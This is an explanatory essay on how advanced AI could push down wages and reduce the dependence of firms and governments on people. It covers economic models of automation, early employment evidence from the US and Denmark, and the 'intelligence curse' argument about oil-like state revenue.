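In Korinek and Suh's model, all work consists of small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding numbers is near the bottom, and walking over rough ground is much higher, although people find it easy. Machines can do every task below a certain line, and the line rises steadily. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for less of another.

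Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the number of workers. One unit of capital does as much as one worker on any automated task. Wages stay above what a unit of capital earns as long as

K ÷ Φ > L ÷ (1 − Φ)

As automation advances, capital is spread over more tasks and workers over fewer. When the capital available for each automated task equals the labour available for each remaining one, workers are no longer scarce, and an employer will pay a person only what it would pay to use a machine.

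In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital per worker. Their formulas then give these results, with output and wages both set at 1 before any automation:

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

In this economy, wages rise almost sevenfold and then lose 85% of their value while 9% of tasks still need a person. Early on, automating a task frees workers for others where they are badly needed, and output grows quickly. Later, automating another task brings little gain because capital is already spread thinly over most tasks, and displaced workers compete for the few that remain. Workers would see only rising pay until shortly before the collapse, so a long record of rising wages is weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

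More capital postpones the fall. With 100 units per worker instead of ten, labour stays scarce until machines can do 99% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and they simulate it under four assumptions:

- If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never run out, output and wages both keep rising, at about the pace rich countries are used to.
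- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If machines can do everything within 5 years, the collapse comes after about 3.
- If AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves many harder tasks, wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

What happens to wages in the long run depends on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can be. Korinek and Suh think there may be, because the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. If there is a limit, wages eventually collapse, however much people save and invest.

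These dates are illustrations. Korinek and Suh took the 20 years and the 5 years from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, and they assumed that a task is automated as soon as a machine can do it. They also show that the result changes easily. If AI speeds up research enough, wages can rise again after a collapse, because each hour of work produces more. If minerals or energy run short, wages fall even if some tasks always need people.

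A government could slow automation to protect wages. In the 20-year scenario, Korinek and Suh find that this would keep wages rising instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

### Pay and the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) supposes that AI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He then asks what people would still do and what they would earn.

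His answer depends on whether the work is a bottleneck, meaning that it has to expand for the economy to keep growing. He suggests energy, food, logistics, science and national security as examples. Output can keep growing without any increase in supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges and academic economists. People cannot expand bottleneck work fast enough by themselves, so AI eventually does all of it, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

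Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. That possibility is less comforting than it sounds, because he finds that pay for the work left to people has the same upper limit as pay for the rest.

The ceiling is easy to see with an example. Suppose $2 of computing does an hour of a person's work equally well. An employer who now pays $25 an hour can save $23 by switching. The person can keep the job by accepting less, but no employer will pay more than $2. A full year of 2,000 hours would then bring in at most $4,000. If the wage fell to $1.50, employers would go back to hiring people, and the extra demand would push it up towards $2 again. In general,

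highest wage = computing needed for an hour of the work × price of computing

When AI's work needs more checking than a person's, an employer will pay more for the person. Suppose an hour of AI work costs $2 to run and $15 to check, while an hour of a person's work costs $3 to check. The employer would then pay the person up to $14 an hour. This is one reason wages have not already dropped to the price of the electricity and chips that AI runs on. But a worker whose wage depends on this difference in checking costs will lose pay as AI becomes more dependable, even if AI never gets any cheaper to run.

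Restrepo expects the ceiling to stop falling eventually, because each kind of work takes some minimum amount of computing, and computing power always has other valuable uses. But labour's share of income still shrinks as computing power grows. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing and the economy has another 100, people can earn up to half of all income. When the economy has 900 units, they can earn at most 10%, and when it has 9,900, at most 1%. Total pay stays the same while output grows fiftyfold, and almost all of the growth goes to the owners of the computing power. Workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), so a fall to 1% would be unprecedented.

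Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, argues that workers as a group would still earn more than they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they had produced before, and the economy would gain from letting them. This is a good argument, but it guarantees less than it seems to. Its baseline is an economy with no computing power, and today's wages are already higher than that because people work with machines. In Korinek and Suh's example, too, the wage never drops below its level before automation, yet it falls 85% from its peak. The guarantee also covers only workers' total earnings, so many workers could lose while others gain.

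The effect on workers would depend on whether chips or software limits what AI can do. If AI can do the work but there are too few chips, Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout the transition and workers move gradually from one task to the next. If chips are plentiful and each software advance immediately enables AI to do a new occupation, people in that occupation can lose much of their pay at once.

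### Comparative advantage

A standard reply is that people will always have work, even if AI is better at everything. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making every product, because each can specialize in the products it gives up least to make. This principle, called comparative advantage, also applies to people and AI.

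Suppose one chip can write 100 reports in an hour or handle 10 customer calls. A person can write one report or handle one call. The chip is better at both, but each call it takes costs it 10 reports, while each call a person takes costs only one. It makes sense for people to take calls. How much they can earn depends on the price of an hour on the chip:

| | Scarce chips | Plentiful chips |
|---|---|---|
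| One hour on a chip | $300 | $20 |
| Cost of an AI report | $3 | $0.20 |
| Cost of an AI call | $30 | $2 |
| Most a person can earn in an hour of calls | $30 | $2 |

When chips are scarce, comparative advantage protects wages well, because an hour of a person's time saves a tenth of an hour of chip time, worth $30. When chips are plentiful, people still have a comparative advantage in calls and can still find work, but it pays $2 an hour. Ricardo's principle does not guarantee that people can live on what they earn.

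If AI prices keep falling as fast as Epoch AI has measured, it will take little more than a year to get from the left column to the right. This could slow down if demand for AI outgrew the supply of chips. Companies would then bid up the price of computing, and people would be worth hiring to save computing time.

Restrepo also argues that comparative advantage would not leave any essential work entirely to people. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold the economy back. AI therefore has to do some of that work too, and the price then depends on what it costs to have AI do it. Similarly, when a small country trades with a huge one, the huge country makes both goods and its costs set the prices.

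Whether $2 an hour is enough depends on what things cost. If AI also made food, clothes and medicine ten times cheaper, $2 would buy what $20 buys now. AI is much less likely to make land cheaper, and data centres and power plants would compete with people for land and energy. Restrepo concedes that his no-AI zone fails if it has to buy these resources at prices the AI economy has driven up. He thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. That seems reasonable for energy, but a person who needs to live near the centre of a large city cannot rely on AI to expand the supply of land there.

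Korinek and Stiglitz note that people who cannot feed and house themselves on their pay cannot work well either, so without government support, wages below the cost of living would eventually lead to unemployment. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect some demand for human work almost indefinitely, but it gives little reason to expect a decent wage.

### Work that customers want a person to do

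If a customer insists on a person, no amount of computing can replace one, so competition from computers no longer limits the worker's pay. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, considered this preference for people the strongest reason to expect human work to last. People go to plays and football matches to see what other people can do. They go back to a bar because they like the staff, and they may work harder for a coach than for an exercise video.

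Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether anyone would keep sick children away from much better medical care because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh raise a similar doubt about "nostalgic jobs", their term for roles that society reserves for people. If AI judges were clearly fairer, for example, it might become hard to justify leaving a defendant's fate to a person. They add that customers might not be able to tell a robot from a person.

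Restrepo is more convincing about medicine than about entertainment. Patients see doctors to get better, but chess fans want to watch people play, however strong the engines are.

A preference for services provided by people would not have to be very common to support wages. Suppose output grows tenfold and people spend 10% of all income on services that only a person can provide. Workers would receive the equivalent of 100% of today's output, up from 60% now. Their total pay would rise by two-thirds, even though their share of income would fall from 60% to 10%. If people spent only 2% of income this way, total pay would fall by two-thirds. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth, and the answer matters more than any of the theory.

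The money might also go to very few people. A concert can reach millions of listeners, and a famous musician can earn more than thousands of bar staff combined. Many former accountants and programmers would have to find something that others wanted from them personally.

### Physical work

In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee also pointed to people's dexterity, writing that no robot could clear a restaurant table as well as a busboy. Robots have improved since then, but most of the evidence that AI can do people's work still comes from computer tasks.

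The ceiling on pay also applies to physical work, but there the employer has to pay for a machine as well as computing. If a robot costs $60,000 and lasts for 10,000 hours of work, it costs $6 an hour. Computing, power and repairs might add another $4, so a person doing the same job could earn up to $10 an hour. Physical work would probably hold its value for longer than work that software can do, because software can spread to millions of workplaces in a day, while manufacturers have to build each robot.

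AI could affect the pay of electricians and nurses before any robot could do their work. If it displaced large numbers of office workers, many of them would retrain for the trades that remained, and the extra competition would hold down pay. But a richer economy would also increase demand for houses, power lines and care. This case best fits Korinek and Suh's scenario in which a block of tasks is suddenly automated. In that scenario, wages fall sharply and recover years later, provided machines take a long time to learn the remaining tasks.

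### The comparison with horses

Leontief compared workers with horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph took over some of their work. An observer in 1900 could have concluded that new technology always created more work for horses. Cars and tractors then replaced most of them, and by 1960 only three million were left. Leontief did not think lower wages could protect workers' jobs. Farmers could have delayed the switch to tractors by feeding their horses fewer oats, he wrote, but tractors kept improving and horses need a minimum amount of food.

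The comparison with horses shows that a long history of adapting to machines does not guarantee that adaptation will continue, but it does not show that people are about to be replaced as horses were. Horses could do only a few things, as a writer in Commonweal notes, mainly pulling and carrying, so a single invention was enough to replace them. People can learn thousands of jobs, which gives them a large advantage, but only until machines can do all of those jobs.

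Leontief made an exception for "creative imagination", which he thought machines could not replace. That exception looks much weaker now that AI has proved a famous conjecture with a completely new construction.

The comparison between workers and horses fails most clearly outside the labour market. The economy never depended on horses' spending. Owners stopped breeding horses when they had no use for them, but employers do not decide how many people are born. Leontief wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. He joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress would have found the money to put them out to pasture. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt and own things.

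### Living on income from capital

If everyone owned enough of the chips and robots, people could lose their jobs and still become richer. But ownership is now very uneven. Credit Suisse estimated that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014, and the economist Thomas Piketty found that the poorer half of the population has never owned much more than 5% of the wealth in any known society. Most people would be badly off if they had to live on the capital they have now.

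Governments could change that. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund and pays almost every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest a similar "robot dividend", and Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend taxing land and other things that nobody can produce more of. Unlike a tax on wages, which can discourage people from working, a tax on land doesn't reduce the supply.

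Replacing workers' lost income would take a small share of the economy. If output grew tenfold and labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, workers would lose income equal to half of today's output, or 5% of the larger economy. The United States and most of Europe already tax and redistribute a far larger share of their output.

The economic argument gives much stronger grounds for thinking that people could lose their wages than for thinking that they would have to be poor. Whether they would receive other income is a political question, and governments that no longer depended on workers' taxes might have less reason to provide it. Income from capital would not restore their bargaining power, because people who live on dividends cannot go on strike.

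### Why firms would replace people anyway

These results can happen even if nobody wants them. Kulveit and colleagues, who are mainly worried about people losing influence over society, describe four pressures that push firms to use AI even when their managers would rather keep their staff.

Competition is the most familiar reason firms would replace people with AI. Once AI makes better decisions than a firm's staff, a firm that insists on having people approve every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and it will have to follow or lose its customers. Its managers may realise that mass layoffs would leave fewer people able to buy what businesses sell. But their own workers are a tiny share of their customers, so keeping them on would cost the firm a great deal and do almost nothing to maintain demand.

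AI systems are attractive to investors because they can be copied. A law firm that wants to double in size has to find and train as many lawyers as it already has, and its best lawyer can handle only so many cases. If an AI system can do the work, the firm can run as many copies as it can pay for, day and night and in any country. Copying helps most when the work can be split into separate tasks, and less when a firm needs independent judgements.

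Regulation can lead a firm to choose AI even when a person would do the work for less. Suppose a worker is paid $20 an hour and AI can do the same work for $22. If the employer also has to pay $4 an hour in social contributions for the worker, AI becomes $2 cheaper. The firm saves money by switching to AI, and the government loses the contributions. Kulveit and colleagues are right that employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that don't apply to software, but they go too far when they write that AI operates "in a regulatory vacuum". The European Union has its AI Act, and in many countries only a licensed person can prescribe drugs or represent a client in court. Such licensing rules can keep people in these jobs long after AI could do the work.

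The last pressure is falling investment in human skills, which can start before AI is good enough to replace anyone. Translators and radiologists take years to train. A student who expects AI to do the work by the time they qualify will choose another career, and a firm that expects the same will hire fewer beginners. This does little harm if AI improves as expected, but otherwise there will be too few experienced people, and firms may have to use AI for work it does badly.

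This process could also correct itself. A shortage of experienced radiologists would raise their pay, and higher pay would attract students again. But the students would need years to qualify and would have to believe the jobs would still be there. The effect should therefore appear in employment figures for beginners before it appears in those for the workforce as a whole.

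## What has happened to jobs so far

By late 2026, researchers had found no mass unemployment from AI, but they had found a growing shortfall of jobs for young people in the occupations where AI is most useful. Employers seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff, so any effect of AI is hard to separate from other things that slow hiring.

### Young workers in the United States

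In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare employment in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. An occupation is highly exposed if AI could speed up or take over many of its tasks, as in programming or customer service. They reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to other groups, after allowing for how each firm was doing overall.

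A year later, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the records to June 2026. On a simpler measure that does not adjust for firms, the gap between young workers in highly exposed occupations and those in less exposed ones had grown from 15% to 19%.

Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there are now 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Roughly half of that 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job.

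Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to support their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can most easily replace knowledge that people have written down. A new accountant mostly knows the textbook rules, while an experienced one also knows which clients' figures need a second look.

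### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

The American records show who works in which occupation, but not which firms use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) includes that information for Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with the national statistics office to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, journalism and customer support. They then linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours.

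Researchers compared how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's launch for chatbot users and for similar non-users. If both groups' earnings rose by 6%, for instance, the estimated effect of AI on earnings would be zero. The actual estimates were very close to zero for both earnings and hours, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after the launch. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

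Low use does not explain the lack of an effect. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained staff to use them, 93% of workers had used one and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some also changed occupation, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but they were too few to noticeably raise the average.

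Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, much as in the United States. But firms that encouraged chatbot use had cut back on young workers no more than other firms. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, because if AI were the cause, the firms using it should need fewer beginners.

The Danish study has two weaknesses. Its records stop in December 2024, when AI agents could do far less than they can now, and the American gap has widened since. Comparing firms can also miss effects that spread beyond the firm using AI. If a retailer writes its advertisements with AI and stops paying an outside agency, the agency will hire fewer beginners whether or not it uses AI. The Danish and American findings can therefore both be correct, but they don't show how much of the decline AI caused.

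### Interest rates, over-hiring and outsourcing

ChatGPT's effects on jobs are hard to measure because of when it was released. Interest rates had risen sharply during 2022, making expansion more expensive, and many companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so any decline before then must have had another cause.

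Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, where much of the over-hiring had happened, and when they accounted for occupations' exposure to rising interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening well after interest rates peaked. By November 2022, young workers in jobs exposed to AI had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, so the later fall was more than a return to normal.

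Other checks gave less support to the AI explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, which suggests that part of it reflects weaker demand for certain kinds of graduates. Some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring, as the original 13% estimate did, still point in the same direction but now depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation. A 2026 study by Tucker at the US Census Bureau found broadly similar patterns in government records but did not establish their cause.

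Outsourcing is harder to rule out. If a company closes a junior position in Chicago and hires someone in Manila, US payroll records show only the lost job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, especially since the gap has kept widening, but attributing the whole 19% to AI would be a mistake.

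A larger estimate that circulated in November 2026 is weaker evidence. It comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to found. The two groups calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend and compared it with actual employment, about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But nobody knows whether the old trend would have continued without AI, and the researchers caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

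### Fewer hires and few layoffs

Employers' accounts fit the payroll records. *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews by Anthropic's economists at 58 companies that use its Claude models. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of these companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies that cut hiring expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third of the reductions came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%.

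Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure is weak evidence about businesses in general. It also sells AI, and its customers are likely to be keener on it than most firms. The low number of layoffs may be misleading too. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies were cutting back on contractors first, especially those abroad. When someone at a foreign contractor loses work, it doesn't count as a layoff at the American client.

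Little of this shows up in national unemployment figures. In June 2026, Yale University's Budget Lab, which tracks AI and the US labour market, found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That is compatible with a large gap among young workers. If a group would normally hold 3% of all jobs, a 19% shortfall in that group would amount to less than 0.6% of all jobs. A graduate who takes a job in a café instead also isn't counted as unemployed.

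Anthropic has tried to predict where displacement would appear first by studying how people use its models. Its Economic Index separates conversations in which users hand over a task (automation) from those in which they work through it with the model (assistance). The fourth edition sampled 2 million conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combined usage data with estimates of what language models can do, giving more weight to automated uses. It found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but tentative signs that hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds had slowed, as TechInformed reports.

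The distinction between automation and assistance applies to tasks, though, not to jobs. An accountant who has Claude draft a letter has automated a task and may spend the time saved on another client. A programmer who works closely with Claude all day is using it for assistance, but may get enough done that the firm never hires a second programmer.

### Call centres

Customer service is a good test of displacement because the work is mostly conversation and companies were early to use chatbots for it. A 2025 study found that AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. At that rate, a call centre could handle the same volume with 13% fewer working hours, and would need 15% more work to keep all its staff busy.

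Worldwide call-centre employment in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, has 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, and only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

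Before ChatGPT's launch, call-centre employment in middle-income countries grew at about the same pace as other office work. Afterwards it stalled or fell, while other office work kept growing. A weak economy or high interest rates would probably have affected both, so the difference strengthens the case that AI is partly responsible.

Revelio also traced where call centre workers in these countries went when they left for other work. There were new jobs for displaced workers, as economists who doubt mass unemployment would expect, but half of those who left took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher.

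Contact centre and business process companies in the Philippines, one of the main centres of the industry, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of about 4%, and employed 1.68 million people, according to the industry association's figures in *AI remains helpful to contact centers—group* (Ayeng, 2026). Job growth in one country doesn't rule out a global decline. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, a decline of 3.7%, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

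Some of that work may have moved abroad. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that American companies were still hiring offshore call-centre workers in large numbers in August 2026. AI could encourage this, since it helps inexperienced staff most. Outsourcing can explain why the United States is losing these jobs and the Philippines is gaining them, but it can't by itself explain why the world total is shrinking, because moving a job abroad leaves that total unchanged.

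The Philippine figures also cover a broader set of services than call centres and an earlier period than Revelio's latest readings. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that job growth there is slowing even as revenue rises. The wider outsourcing industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. The economist JC Punongbayan notes in The Straits Times that the new figure would require growth of about 4% a year, close to the 3.7% the industry achieved in 2025, so the old target may simply have been too ambitious. Clients may also be holding back because of US proposals to restrict offshore call centres.

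Call centres can cut many jobs without laying anyone off. Contact Center Pipeline estimates that 30% to 45% of staff at American contact centres leave each year. At 30% turnover, a company can cut its staff by 5% in a year by leaving one vacancy in six unfilled. Layoff counts don't include the people it would otherwise have hired.

### From doing the work to supervising it

Many people who keep their jobs now do different work. For *Humans in the Loop* (2026), the MIT researchers Armstrong and Shah and their colleagues studied more than 20 companies, mostly large firms in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Between 2023 and 2025, they interviewed the people in charge of AI and, where they could, the people using it. Across these companies, employees moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some customer service representatives, for example, now oversee a chatbot's conversations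 with customers instead of talking to customers themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare them to machinists, who once operated a mill by hand and now watch a computer run it.

Supervising automated systems can be a good job or a bad one. Nuclear plant operators have interesting, well-paid work, whereas jobs minding automated machines in factories often pay less and are harder to fill. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar range with AI, from interpreting difficult results to tediously checking its output. They argue that employers have a lot of choice about which kind of job they create.

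The MIT study is less informative about how many people will keep these jobs. Armstrong and Shah, who received part of their funding from Google, spoke mostly to managers and did not try to measure effects on total employment. The number of jobs depends heavily on how much AI output one person can supervise. If a representative can oversee three conversations at once, the company needs a third as many representatives for the same number of calls.

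Anthropic's staff delegate more work to AI agents than most workers do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Human attention now limits how much the agents can usefully do, which is a reason to keep employing people, at least until the agents need less checking.

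Anthropic increasingly hires experienced people for technical work. Since early 2025, junior employees have fallen from 21% to 14% of its technical staff, and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告* (2026). These figures are shares, so Anthropic would employ more juniors than before if its technical staff had grown by more than half over that period. A company can more easily do without beginners while it can hire experienced people trained elsewhere.

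### Early figures and eventual replacement

Most of the evidence so far concerns chatbots that helped people with parts of their jobs. There is little evidence about agents that can do a day's work without help, because they are new and companies take years to reorganise around a technology. The finding that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish earnings by 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the agents of 2026, though it is good evidence about chatbots. Stable pay is also little reassurance, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model can keep rising until shortly before they collapse.

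Past predictions are a reason not to assume the worst. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. He was judging the job by one of its tasks, reading scans. AI did improve at that task, but the number of radiologists has grown, as Armstrong and Shah note.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Nothing close to Amodei's prediction has happened yet, but his range runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

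The growing gap among young workers doesn't establish whether AI is replacing people, because employers may be holding off on hiring only because they expect AI to improve, and they could change their minds. The evidence of replacement would be much stronger if experienced workers began to fall behind too, if their pay dropped, or if firms that use AI heavily cut staff faster than similar firms that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found no comparable gap among experienced workers by June 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates their figures every month, but researchers would need newer surveys like the Danish ones to find out whether the firms using AI are the ones cutting jobs.

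## How AI could displace people in politics and government

People who lost their jobs to AI would still have their votes, and in a democracy a majority could vote to share the wealth that AI produces. But governments also listen to citizens because they need them to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run public offices and courts. If AI took over these roles, a government could ignore its citizens with much less risk to itself.

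### What governments need from citizens

The sociologist Charles Tilly explained much of Europe's political history this way in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Rulers fought one another constantly, and as war grew more expensive, they had to get money, supplies and men from people who could hide what they owned or rebel. Force alone was costly, so rulers also bargained, conceding parliaments, courts and eventually broader political rights. In Tilly's account, few rulers intended this result, which was a side effect of preparing for war.

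Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Tilly, note that modern states also need educated workers. They argue that this need led autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan to invest in public education, which helped both countries become democracies two generations later. But being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can also organise and refuse to cooperate. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved, and China's government collects taxes from hundreds of millions of workers who cannot vote it out.

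Governments depend on people in several ways, and their dependence on people's taxes is the easiest to measure. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from people's wages and spending. A general strike that stopped those payments for a month would cost it $6.7 billion, or 6.7% of its annual revenue. Now suppose AI companies grow until the government collects $200 billion a year, only $10 billion of it from people. The same strike would cost it 0.4% of its annual revenue. The government would also lose little revenue if it let schools decline, because so little of its revenue would come from people.

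Governments depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. During the coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Rulers also have to be careful how they treat the families and towns their soldiers come from. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both restraints, through surveillance that finds the organisers of a protest before it starts and weapons that need no soldier to fire them.

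A government could gain much of this freedom long before it had an army without people. If one person can supervise 50 armed drones, a ruler who once needed 10,000 loyal soldiers would need only 200. But people would still have to repair, fuel and guard the machines, so this dependence will probably last longer than the others.

Weapons have changed the balance of power between rulers and ruled before. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine retell an ancient example in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on how AI could change the incentives of governments and companies. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely. AI weapons could have either effect. If they require huge data centres and specialised factories, they will favour governments,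 but rebels could also buy or build cheap drones. Surveillance more clearly favours the government, which already holds most of the records.

Officials and judges restrain a government because laws have no effect until someone applies them. A tax inspector can refuse to harass an opposition newspaper, a clerk can leak an illegal order, and a judge can rule against the minister who appointed them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems that worked as intended would not take bribes, build their own power base or disobey for reasons of conscience. The same system could therefore appeal to an honest reformer who wants to end bribery and to an autocrat who wants to end disobedience. Governments' dependence on officials could be the first kind of dependence on people that AI reduces, because much of an official's work is reading and writing documents.

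### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

A rentier state already needs its citizens less than most governments do, because it gets much of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put other governments in this position. They expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose their reason to invest in people, and they call this the "intelligence curse."

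In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine adapt the idea of the "resource curse", the tendency of many resource-rich countries to have slow growth and bad government. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine think the curse will be taking hold when other governments start to depend on AI companies for revenue as these two depend on oil.

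But oil income alone does not determine how a government treats people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two autocracies that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle controlled the money.

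Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to the threat of revolt, which pushed rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because the government could detect most plots early and a ruler who had bought peace with welfare could later return to repression. Their argument is plausible, but it means that much of the danger comes from AI surveillance and weapons rather than from the change in revenue.

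Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He suggested several reasons. Oil-rich governments can keep taxes low and spending high, which weakens demands for a say in how they use the money. They can also afford stronger security forces, and their people may not move into the industrial and service jobs that helped create pressure for democracy elsewhere.

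Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons do not separate the effect of oil from other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been an autocracy even without oil. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and checked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such tendency, and many of their calculations suggested that resources helped democracy.

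Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, but governments took over the industry and began collecting the money themselves. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the profits, which also matters for AI. A government that hosts the leading AI companies could become rich without its workers. A government whose citizens lose their jobs to foreign AI could lose its tax base and gain nothing in return.

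Norway is the most encouraging case. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press. Its government put the profits into a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not.

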